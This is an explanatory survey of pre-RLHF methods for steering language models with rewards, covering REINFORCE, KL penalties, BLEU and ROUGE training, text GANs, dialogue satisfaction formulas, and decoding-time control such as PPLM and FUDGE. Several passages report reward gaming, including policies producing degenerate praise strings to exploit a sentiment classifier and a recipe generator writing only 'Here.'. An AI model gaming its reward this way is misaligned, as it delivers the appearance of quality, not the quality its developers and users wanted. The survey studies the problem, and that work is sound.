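# Steering language models with learned rewards before RLHF, and what later training kept

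## What it means to steer a language model with a reward

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. Steering one means making it more likely to produce text with a property its developers want, such as a positive tone or helpfulness. A reward is a number that scores a text for that property. In the best-known method of steering with rewards, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a model to people's judgments of text, then train the language model to produce text that the fitted model scores highly. RLHF became the standard way to train assistants in 2022, but researchers had already spent years using many of the same techniques to steer text generators with evaluation scores, classifiers and human ratings.

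### Tokens, logits and temperature

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues steered in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

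The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities above become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Ziegler and colleagues used T = 0.7 to generate continuations of book excerpts, because a temperature below 1 improved the samples. Temperature gives crude control over the output, but it doesn't depend on what the text is about or whether anyone would like it.

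### Why prediction is not enough

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text. They adjust its weights, the numerical parameters of the network, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this amounts to fitting the distribution of the training text as closely as possible. The model before any steering is called the base model.

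A base model is good at continuing a document, but answering a person is a different task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares two models' outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and where 2009 falls in the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training that included RLHF, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. The first output may still be a reasonable prediction, since many web pages look like that. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page differs from following a user's instructions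 helpfully and safely. Making the model larger does not solve this, as their labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

One remedy is to collect examples of good answers and train the model to predict those. This helps, and developers still do it, but Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described a weakness in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. During training the model predicts each word from human-written text, but during generation it predicts from its own earlier output, so its mistakes compound. They called this mismatch exposure bias. They also objected that the training loss applies word by word, whereas researchers judge a summary or a translation by scoring the whole output. Both problems are reasons to let the model write complete texts during training and to score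 those texts.

Steering a model is also difficult when nobody can write down the goal. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of humour, where it is hard to state criteria for a funny reply, though people can react to one when they see it.

### Policy, reward and expected reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores on its own actions. Its terms apply to text fairly directly. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model computes these probabilities, so "policy" here means the language model that reinforcement learning adjusts. Chaudhari and colleagues note that text is simpler than games or robots in one way, because once the policy has produced a token, the next state is certain to be the old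 text plus that token.

The reward r(x, y) scores an output y for a prompt x, usually once, when the text is complete. Some rewards are fixed formulas. BLEU, which Papineni (2002) presented in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in professional reference translations. Papineni included a penalty for translations that are too short, because a system could otherwise score well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct. ROUGE, a family of measures from *ROUGE* (2004), counts the word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with summaries written by people.

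Both measures compare text with references by simple rules, and Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* gives that limitation as a reason to use human judgments instead. A learned reward replaces the formula with a score from a model fitted to data. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward.

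Whatever the source of the score, the usual goal is a high expected reward, the average score over the texts that the policy would write:

E[r] = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y), summed over all possible texts y and averaged over prompts x

That sum has too many terms to compute directly, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. Ordinary gradient training also doesn't work on a score like BLEU, because the score jumps when one word replaces another and so has no gradient to follow.

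### The REINFORCE update

An algorithm from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gets around both obstacles, because it needs only samples and their scores. Draw a text y from the policy, obtain its reward r, and change each weight w by

Δw = α × (r − b) × ∂ log π(y) / ∂w

Here α is the step size and b is a baseline, a reference level for the reward. The last factor measures how the log-probability of the sampled text changes with the weight. The update therefore makes a text more probable when its reward is above the baseline and less probable when it is below it. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it can be any number from any source. Williams named the method REINFORCE, an acronym for the formula in words: reward increment = nonnegative factor × offset reinforcement × characteristic eligibility.

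Suppose a policy writes one token, either "good" or "bad", and both logits are 0, so each token has probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". Let α = 1 and b = 0, and treat the two logits as the weights. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability is then +0.5 with respect to its own logit and −0.5 with respect to the other.

- If the draw is "good", its logit rises to 0.5 and the logit of "bad" falls to −0.5. The probability of "good" goes from 0.5 to 0.73.
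- If the draw is "bad", the reward is 0 and nothing changes.

Averaged over the two draws, the logit of "good" rises by 0.25, which is exactly the slope of the expected reward at that point. Williams proved more generally that if every weight has the same step size, the average update points along the gradient of expected reward, even though no step computes that gradient.

Setting the baseline to 0.5 makes the update steadier. A draw of "good" now gets +0.5 and a draw of "bad" gets −0.5, and either one moves the probability of "good" to 0.62. The average step is the same as before, but the policy no longer has to draw "good" to learn. With real text, a baseline only reduces the noise rather than removing it as it does here. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict a suitable baseline at each step.

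The log-probability of a longer text is a sum over its tokens, and a single reward at the end multiplies every term. Training on a well-scored text therefore pushes up the probability of every token in it, including any that made the text worse. Separating the tokens that helped from those that didn't requires many samples.

Because this signal is weak, the starting point matters a lot. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from random weights in a reasonable time. They compared untrained and trained models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. An untrained model has a perplexity near the size of its vocabulary, about 10,000 in their case, while a good language model on one of their datasets reached 50. So they trained on prediction first and added the reward afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues likewise started from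 a pretrained GPT-2.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Since the base model supplies the grammar and the knowledge, researchers want to know how far a reward has pulled the policy away from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base model ρ,

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of a text's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model, taken over texts sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

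Suppose the base model ρ gives "good" and "bad" probabilities of 0.5 each, and the steered policy π gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence KL(π ‖ ρ) is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(ρ ‖ π) is 0.51 nats. Chaudhari and colleagues describe prediction training as minimising a divergence with the training text first, but measurements of steering usually put the policy first.

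The divergence accumulates with each token of a text. In one experiment with 24-token continuations, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a total of 8 nats. That is a third of a nat per token on average, slightly less than the shift in the example. They limited the divergence by subtracting a multiple of it, called the KL penalty, from the reward.

### Three places where a reward can act

A reward can act on the model's weights, on the choice of each token during generation, or on the choice among finished texts.

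REINFORCE and its successors change the model's weights. Most of the extra computation happens during training. Afterwards the model generates text at its ordinary speed without using the reward, but it has to be trained again for each new goal.

Decoding-time control changes the token probabilities as the model generates text, without changing its weights. In the toy case, a classifier might give "good" a score of 0.9 and "bad" a score of 0.1. Multiplying these scores by the base model's equal probabilities, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, immediately gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues list examples from 2019 and 2020 in which a second, usually smaller language model steers the first. Such methods have to score incomplete text, and they add computation at every token.

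The simplest option is to generate several complete texts and keep the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. Four draws from the unmodified toy model include at least one "good" with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, about 0.94. This takes four generations for one output, and it won't find a text that the base model practically never writes. Selection can also be used to change the model's weights. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, developers filter samples with a reward model and then fine-tune on the ones they keep.

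### What "pre-RLHF" means

The technique was in use before it became well known. In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose among GPT-2's outputs, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained the policy against it with a KL penalty. These are the central parts of RLHF, but the name had not settled. Lambert recalls that in the early days people also called it reinforcement learning from human preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in 2022, they used the name RLHF and said that their method followed Ziegler's group and a 2020 project on summarization. They extended the method to the whole range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models.

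Lambert treats InstructGPT as the source of the canonical recipe, and later in 2022 OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. "Pre-RLHF" is therefore best read as "before RLHF became the standard recipe in 2022". This definition includes the 2019 experiments even though they already used RLHF, and it fits the history better than a clean break would.

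- 1992: Williams publishes REINFORCE.
- 2015: Ranzato and colleagues train text generators directly on BLEU and ROUGE.
- 2017: Jaques and colleagues fine-tune a sequence model on rewards from music theory while holding it near its pretrained version.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train agents for Atari games and simulated robots on human comparisons of behaviour.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues apply a reward learned from human comparisons to GPT-2.
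- 2019–2020: Dathathri and colleagues, then Krause and colleagues, steer generation with a second model.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues train summarizers on human comparisons.
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues publish InstructGPT, and ChatGPT follows within the year.

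## Evaluation scores, discriminators and classifiers as rewards

REINFORCE can use a numerical reward from any source, so developers have to choose one. Before RLHF became standard, they mostly used a hand-written metric, a formula fitted to users' satisfaction, a discriminator or an attribute classifier. A discriminator is trained to tell human text from machine text, and an attribute classifier estimates the probability that a text has some property, such as positive sentiment.

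| Reward | What developers fit it to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written metric | Nothing, since people write the formula | Good wording that the reference texts happen not to use |
| Satisfaction formula | Users' survey answers | Anything that the system does not log |
| Discriminator | Human texts and the model's own texts | Variety across texts, and usefulness to a reader |
| Attribute classifier | Texts labelled for one property | Every other property, including grammar |

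### A formula for satisfaction

The satisfaction formula, the oldest of these, comes from spoken dialogue systems, which carry out tasks such as finding a train by talking with a caller. In the 1990s researchers could measure many aspects of a call but had no agreed way to combine the measurements. In one comparison of two timetable systems, the one that asked callers to confirm each detail succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long. The researchers couldn't tell whether success or speed mattered more.

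Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to settle such questions with callers' own ratings. They defined

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success and equals (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that came through correctly and P(E) is the share expected by chance. Each cᵢ is a quantity that should be low, such as the number of utterances used to repair misunderstandings. N rescales each quantity by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression that predicts callers' satisfaction.

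Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. As a result, the less successful of two systems scored higher overall because its calls needed fewer repairs.

Once fitted, such a formula can score new dialogues without a survey, and this makes it usable as a reward. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, tried this on ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. First, 73 people held 219 dialogues with a version that chose at random among several ways of leading the conversation, summarizing a folder and reading messages. The regression then gave

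Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion is whether the caller reported finishing the task, and recognition measures how well the system understood the caller. The last two terms are the rates at which callers interrupted and the system replied that it had not understood. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and it did about as well on dialogues not used to fit it.

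Walker used this score as the reward in Q-learning, an algorithm that works back from the end of a dialogue to estimate the value of each choice. The resulting policy prompted callers step by step and read out the first matching message without asking. Six new callers rated their satisfaction at 31.7 out of 40 on average, compared with 27.5 in the training dialogues. That gain probably overstates the effect of learning, because the training dialogues in which the system led the conversation already averaged 28.9. The average call also lengthened from 312 to 369 seconds, but elapsed time had no weight in the formula.

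The positive weight on rejections shows a risk of using a regression as a reward. If two dialogues are otherwise equal, the formula gives a higher score to the one in which the system failed to understand more often. The weight describes a correlation in the collected dialogues, and a policy should not act on it. ELVIS had little chance to do so because Walker had fixed its reply to a rejection in advance.

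The formula also transferred better to some systems than to others. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that regressions fitted on one system predicted satisfaction much better for a train timetable service than for a voice-dialling service, and that PARADISE could not distinguish between groups of users. By 2021, PARADISE served mostly as a baseline for newer methods, according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021).

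### Asking users only when the reward is uncertain

Researchers can check whether a caller completed a task they assigned, but they usually don't know a real caller's goal. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) therefore learned the reward during live calls, at the same time as the policy. Their system gave callers information on about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. A dialogue earned 20 points for success, minus one point per turn. They learned only the success estimate and kept the rest of this formula fixed.

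A recurrent network compressed each dialogue, whatever its length, into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process then used these numbers to estimate the probability that the dialogue had succeeded. This kind of statistical model predicts from similar past cases and also gives the uncertainty of its predictions. When the estimated probability was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" Otherwise it used the estimate without asking. The model included a noise term because callers sometimes answer carelessly.

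Each policy trained with the learned reward needed about 150 callers' answers over 850 dialogues. Su and colleagues compared these policies with one that trained on every caller's answer. The two approaches performed about equally between dialogues 400 and 500. Between dialogues 500 and 850, callers reported success in 90.9% of dialogues with the learned reward and 87.1% without it. Su and colleagues think the noise term explains the difference.

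The learned reward was much worse at detecting failures. Among the dialogues it scored without using the caller's rating, callers rated 204 as failures, and it identified only 52% of them. Nearly a hundred failed calls therefore earned the success bonus. Callers' answers could also be wrong, since some callers forgot to ask for an address that their instructions required and still reported success.

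### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

The restaurant policy chose among 20 kinds of action, and templates supplied the wording, so a bad reward could produce an annoying call but not broken English. A model that writes freely chooses each word from thousands, which is why Ranzato and colleagues, who used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards, had to pretrain their models first.

After pretraining, the MIXER algorithm introduces the reward gradually, working backwards from the end of the sentence. For a 15-word headline, the model might first train on the opening 12 words by prediction and on the last three by REINFORCE. In the next stage the split is nine and six, and this continues until the reward covers the whole headline. At each stage the policy has only a few new words to explore, and pretraining has already ruled out most bad choices. Mixing the two kinds of training without this gradual schedule failed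 when the model started from random weights.

Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER on small recurrent networks. MIXER raised ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, from 13.0 to 16.2 on news headlines compared with prediction training alone. It also raised BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on image captions.

These gains were partly specific to the metric. On headlines, prediction training alone gave a BLEU score of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.32, but training on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80. If two measures of word overlap can diverge this much, a rise in either is weak evidence that the headlines are better. Neither metric measures factual accuracy. Given an article warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it took no radical measures, MIXER produced a headline that began "greece does not take radical measures". Later work found that optimizing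 these metrics could do more serious damage, which the section on reward hacking covers.

### A discriminator as the reward

BLEU needs reference texts, and a task like writing poems has no obvious reference for each output. A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids the need for references by training two models against each other, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real data. In image GANs, the discriminator's gradient shows how to adjust each pixel slightly. Words can't be adjusted this way, since there is usually no word slightly different from "cat" in the required direction.

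*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used REINFORCE instead, with the discriminator's probability that a text is real as the reward. Because a single score at the end gives little information about individual words, the generator completes the text several times at random after each word, and the average score of these completions becomes the reward for that word. For example, if completions after "the cat sat" average 0.6 and completions after "the cat the" average 0.1, "sat" gets a larger reward than the second "the".

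Training starts with a generator pretrained on prediction, then alternates between updating the generator and updating the discriminator. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

The main test in the SeqGAN paper used a randomly initialized network, the oracle, to produce artificial sequences that stood in for human text. Each generator's score was the average negative log-probability of its samples under the oracle, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, compared with 9.04 for prediction training and 8.95 for a policy rewarded with BLEU. Seventy experts also judged whether Chinese poems were human work. They judged SeqGAN's poems to be human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for an ordinary model's poems and 60% for real poems.

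Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that the oracle score ignores variety, so a model that repeats one very probable sequence gets an excellent score. They lowered the sampling temperature of an ordinary prediction-trained model to 0.4, which brought its score to 5.50, far better than SeqGAN's 8.74. At a temperature of 0.001 the score was 4.58, but the model produced the same sequence over and over.

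To compare models fairly, Caccia and colleagues sampled each one at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety. The ordinary model beat every GAN trained with REINFORCE along the whole curve, on both the artificial task and news text. Tuning did not favor the ordinary model, which got only a sixth as many trials as the 300 they gave their own improved GAN. The randomness of the generator's output also fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The main effect of the discriminator's reward was probably to concentrate the model on its safest outputs, which a lower temperature does without further training.

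This result also counts against one of the original reasons for training on whole texts. Ranzato and colleagues had blamed poor samples on exposure bias, which should affect long texts most. But the ordinary model outperformed the GANs even on long news sentences, and Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of GAN training. A later text GAN, described in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), narrowed the gap considerably. Its global consistency was slightly better than an ordinary model's, but its local consistency was worse.

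### Rewards for coherence and plot

Other researchers used learned rewards for structure that spans several sentences, which BLEU and ROUGE largely miss. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, fitted a reward to the order of steps in cooking recipes. They trained a network to give a recipe and its reversed version representations that were as different as possible. This took no human labels, because anyone can reverse a recipe automatically. The reward for a generated recipe was then

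r = cos(generated, real recipe) − cos(generated, real recipe reversed)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two representations and the real recipe is the one for the same dish.

The network represented each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so scrambling the words within a sentence didn't change the reward. The reward didn't require a complete recipe either. When Bosselut and colleagues trained on this kind of reward alone, the generator's entire recipe for chili grits was "Here." They fixed this by mixing the reward with ordinary prediction training, weighting the two losses at 0.97 and 0.03.

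The mixed version helped when the reward applied to short runs of three to six sentences, so that each sentence received its own score. It then scored 5.60 on a BLEU-style measure of how well the cooking actions matched those in the real recipe, compared with 4.83 for prediction training with no reward. When every word shared one score for the whole recipe, it scored only 4.44.

Wu and Hu (2018), in *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided ungrammatical output by having the policy select sentences from the article. Their reward was the summary's ROUGE score plus a weighted sum of coherence scores for neighbouring sentences. The coherence scores came from a network trained to pick out the sentence that actually came next. On news articles, they reported higher ROUGE than earlier systems and more coherent summaries. Since the coherence score covers only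 neighbouring pairs, it can't detect a summary that drifts off topic a little at each step.

Cho and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, trained two discriminators on data that included hotel reviews. One scored the links between neighbouring sentences, and the other how well a whole continuation fitted what came before. The reward was a pair's score minus the average score of mismatched pairs, so a text had to fit its own context better than it fitted others. For one complaint about an overpriced hotel, the real continuation scored 0.37 for overall coherence, but the links between its sentences scored only between about −0.01 and 0.08, which shows that even good human writing can earn almost no reward when the reward is based only on neighbouring sentences.

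*Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (Tambwekar et al., 2018) rewarded a plot generator for progress towards a chosen ending. This partial credit, called reward shaping, lets the policy learn before it ever reaches the goal. The trained policy reached the ending about 93% of the time, and human readers found the order of its events more plausible. The reward worked for a goal that developers could specify exactly, which is easier than rewarding good storytelling in general.

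### Turning a classifier into a reward

An attribute classifier outputs a probability p, and developers often convert it to log odds before using it as a reward:

r = log( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, and the reward grows without limit as p approaches 1. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores two continuations of "The hotel was":

| Continuation | p(positive) | Log-odds reward |
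|---|---|---|
| "quiet, and the helpful staff let us in though we arrived late" | 0.900 | 2.2 |
| "great great wonderful great loved" | 0.999 | 6.9 |

A very simple classifier could produce these numbers by adding up a weight for each word. With weights of 1.4 for "helpful", 1.2 for "quiet", −0.4 for "late", 1.5 for "great", 1.4 for "wonderful", 1.0 for "loved" and 0 for every other word, the first continuation totals 2.2 and the second 6.9. The sensible sentence even loses points for "late", although it is a compliment because of how the staff responded to the late arrival.

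If the policy draws both continuations and the baseline is their average reward, 4.55, REINFORCE makes the sensible sentence less probable and the string of praise more probable. Using the probability as the reward would rank them the same way, but with a gap of only 0.1. Log odds also keep rising where the probability levels off. One more "great" raises p only from 0.999 to about 0.9998, but it raises the log odds from 6.9 to 8.4.

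Real classifiers are neural networks that take context into account, and they may well score this string low. But developers train them on text people wrote, such as product reviews, and these data do little to determine the score of text no person would write. At first the policy rarely produces such text, because the base model gives it very low probability, but each update towards a high score can make it more common. Ziegler's group limited this drift with their KL penalty. They also found that people preferred the output of a policy trained on human comparisons to that of one trained on their sentiment classifier.

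## Control during decoding

A sentiment classifier can also steer a language model during decoding, without changing its weights. The same base model can then write a positive review for one user and a negative one for the next. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed several such methods, which differ mainly in how they score candidate tokens.

### Bayes' rule for a single token

Let a stand for the attribute, such as positive sentiment. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token xₜ in a text that has the attribute:

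P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a) = P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xₜ) / P(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The first factor on the right comes from the base model. The second is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text will have the attribute if it continues with this token. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a program can ignore it and rescale the products to sum to 1.

Suppose "The hotel was" has three possible next words:

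| Next word | Base model | Classifier | Product | Rescaled | Rescaled, classifier cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dated" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| "central" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| "lovely" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The products sum to 0.41. This is the denominator in Bayes' rule, the chance of a positive text before the program picks the next word.

If the classifier were exact at every step, each denominator would cancel the classifier term from the previous step. The probability of a whole text would then be its base probability times P(a | text) / P(a). Sampling many texts from the base model and keeping only those with the attribute gives the same distribution. But *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) points out that this filtering can be very inefficient. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, each success takes a thousand generations on average.

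Developers often want stronger control than Bayes' rule gives, so they raise the classifier's term to a power. In the last column of the table, where the power is 3, "dated" almost disappears, although it was the base model's most probable word, and "lovely" moves well ahead of "central". With a high enough power, the word the classifier scores highest becomes the most probable almost regardless of its base probability, even if it makes the sentence ungrammatical. The later section on the KL penalty shows that this reweighting is closely related to the objective of reinforcement learning.

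### Scoring the candidates one by one

Weighted decoding multiplies a token's probability by a score, which is the same as adding the score's logarithm to the token's logit. The simplest version adds a fixed bonus to the logits of a list of words, without using a classifier. Yang and Klein tried this for topics such as space and politics. The output often just repeated the listed words, and people rated its fluency at 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for their own method.

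Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, used four trained scorers instead of a list. Their discriminators are cooperative because they help the generator write, whereas a GAN's discriminator competes with it. For a context x and a continuation y, the combined score is

log P(y | x) + λ₁s₁(x, y) + … + λ₄s₄(x, y)

One scorer detects unnatural repetition, and another checks whether the continuation is relevant to the context. A third scores word choice, and the fourth penalizes sentences that contradict or restate earlier ones. The program keeps ten partial texts at a time. It extends each with the base model's ten most probable next words, scores the resulting hundred candidates and samples ten to continue. Holtzman and colleagues learned the weights λ by comparing the scores of generated and human continuations.

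They built this on a recurrent network and asked people to compare five-sentence continuations. For excerpts from novels, people preferred the guided text in 47% of comparisons and the base model's in 32%. For hotel reviews, the figures were 47% and 34%. People also preferred the guided text to the novelist's own continuation, by 53% to 29%, but for hotel reviews they preferred the human text by 57% to 25%. A passage from the middle of an unpublished novel may be hard to follow out of context, so the comparison with novelists probably overstates the system's quality.

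The drawback is that the scorers have to process every candidate separately. The computation grows with the number of candidates, so scoring GPT-2's whole vocabulary at every step would be very slow.

### PPLM: following the classifier's gradient

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, avoids scoring candidates separately. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that stores a set of activations for each earlier token. Its later predictions depend on the earlier text only through these stored numbers. PPLM adjusts them before the model picks the next token:

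1. The model processes the text so far, and the classifier estimates the probability of the attribute.
2. PPLM computes how this probability would change with each stored activation, and shifts the activations a small step in the direction that raises it. It usually repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. The model computes new probabilities from the shifted activations, and the program draws a token.

Gradients cannot pass through a sampled token, which was also the problem for text GANs. PPLM avoids this by giving the classifier a probability-weighted average of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network), using the tokens' current probabilities.

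The classifier can be tiny. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single layer on GPT-2's activations, with about a thousand parameters per attribute. For topics, they used only a word list and took the total probability of the listed words as the score. Increasing that total also made related words outside the list more likely. With a list of science words, for example, the model first wrote about a "question" that had puzzled "philosophers" and only later used a word on the list.

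Without restraint, the gradient steps soon lead to nonsense that the classifier scores highly. PPLM has two safeguards against this. The first is a KL term in the gradient, which pulls the new next-token distribution back towards the original one. The second combines the two distributions, making each token's probability proportional to

(modified probability)^γ × (original probability)^(1−γ)

with γ usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose a token has a modified probability of 0.5 but an original probability of only 0.0001. At γ = 0.9 its combined score is 0.21 before rescaling, while a token with a probability of 0.5 in both distributions keeps a score of 0.5.

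Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They generated 420 passages on seven topics and 90 passages meant to be very positive or very negative. Annotators judged whether each passage had the intended attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency, topics | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
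| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

### Best-of-n sampling

The "best of several" rows use best-of-n sampling, which generates n complete texts and returns the one with the highest score. If each text independently has the attribute with probability p, at least one has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The scorer only has to evaluate finished texts, and the program can generate them in parallel.

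Choosing among ordinary GPT-2 samples gave the intended sentiment 41.5% of the time, slightly more often than a single sample steered by PPLM's gradients, and the text was much more fluent. Combining the two methods raised the rate to 73.7%.

Best-of-n barely improved topic control, partly because GPT-2 rarely wrote on the chosen topic by chance (p = 0.111). The scorer probably also limited the results. If every prompt were equally hard, a perfect scorer choosing between just two samples would succeed about 21% of the time, but the actual success rate was 15.8%. The score was based on a word list, and a passage can be about politics without using many of the listed words.

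### Why a prefix needs its own classifier

Best-of-n avoids a problem that affects the token-by-token methods. The term P(a | x₁…xₜ) in Bayes' rule is a prediction about the finished text, but a classifier trained on whole texts scores a partial text as if it were complete. If 80% of reviews that begin "I expected to hate this hotel" turn out to be positive, the correct score for that opening is 0.8. A classifier trained on finished reviews would probably give it a score near 0, because those words alone are a complaint, and so would steer the model away from an opening that usually leads to praise.

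For this reason, Holtzman and colleagues trained three of their four scorers on prefixes. The fourth looks for contradictions. The end of a sentence can easily change whether it contradicts an earlier one, so they applied this scorer only to complete sentences and kept its last score until the next sentence was finished.

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, trains a classifier to predict the label of a finished text from its prefix. Yang and Klein turn each labelled text into one training example per prefix, all with the label of the finished text. A positive review of 50 tokens becomes 50 positive examples. When an opening occurs in both positive and negative reviews, the classifier learns roughly the share that turn out positive. For two of their three tasks, they trained it on 10 million texts written by GPT-2, so its predictions reflected how GPT-2 tends to continue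 a text.

At each step, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most likely tokens and multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's score for it. Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, it can favour a word that only makes the attribute more likely later. When Yang and Klein asked for text about space, the model wrote of "a mysterious ship". Neither word was on the topic list, but the phrase led naturally to a sentence about landing on "Earth", which was on the list.

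The FUDGE paper also tested whether the method could complete a rhyming couplet, given the first line of one of Shakespeare's. The new line had to have ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of 154 first lines. A GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task succeeded on 21%, and PPLM on none, apparently because its small classifiers could not detect rhythm and rhyme from GPT-2's last layer. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time because the automatic checker rejected loose rhymes and old pronunciations.

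People judged 74% of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated fluency at 4.16 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. FUDGE generated all 420 passages in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. Yang and Klein ran PPLM without best-of-n selection, but selection had added only five points in Dathathri's topic test, much less than the 29-point gap between FUDGE and PPLM.

Other researchers adopted prefix training. In *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022), the discriminator that guides sampling learns from every prefix of each text.

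### Using language models as the classifier

A language model that has learned to write in more than one style can supply the classifier's term itself. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained such a model, with 1.63 billion parameters, from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code naming its source, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews". The model learned to predict text given its code, so a user can choose a style by choosing a code. For the prompt "A knife", the code "Horror" produces a scene with a scream and a giant spider, and "Reviews" produces a satisfied customer's four-star review.

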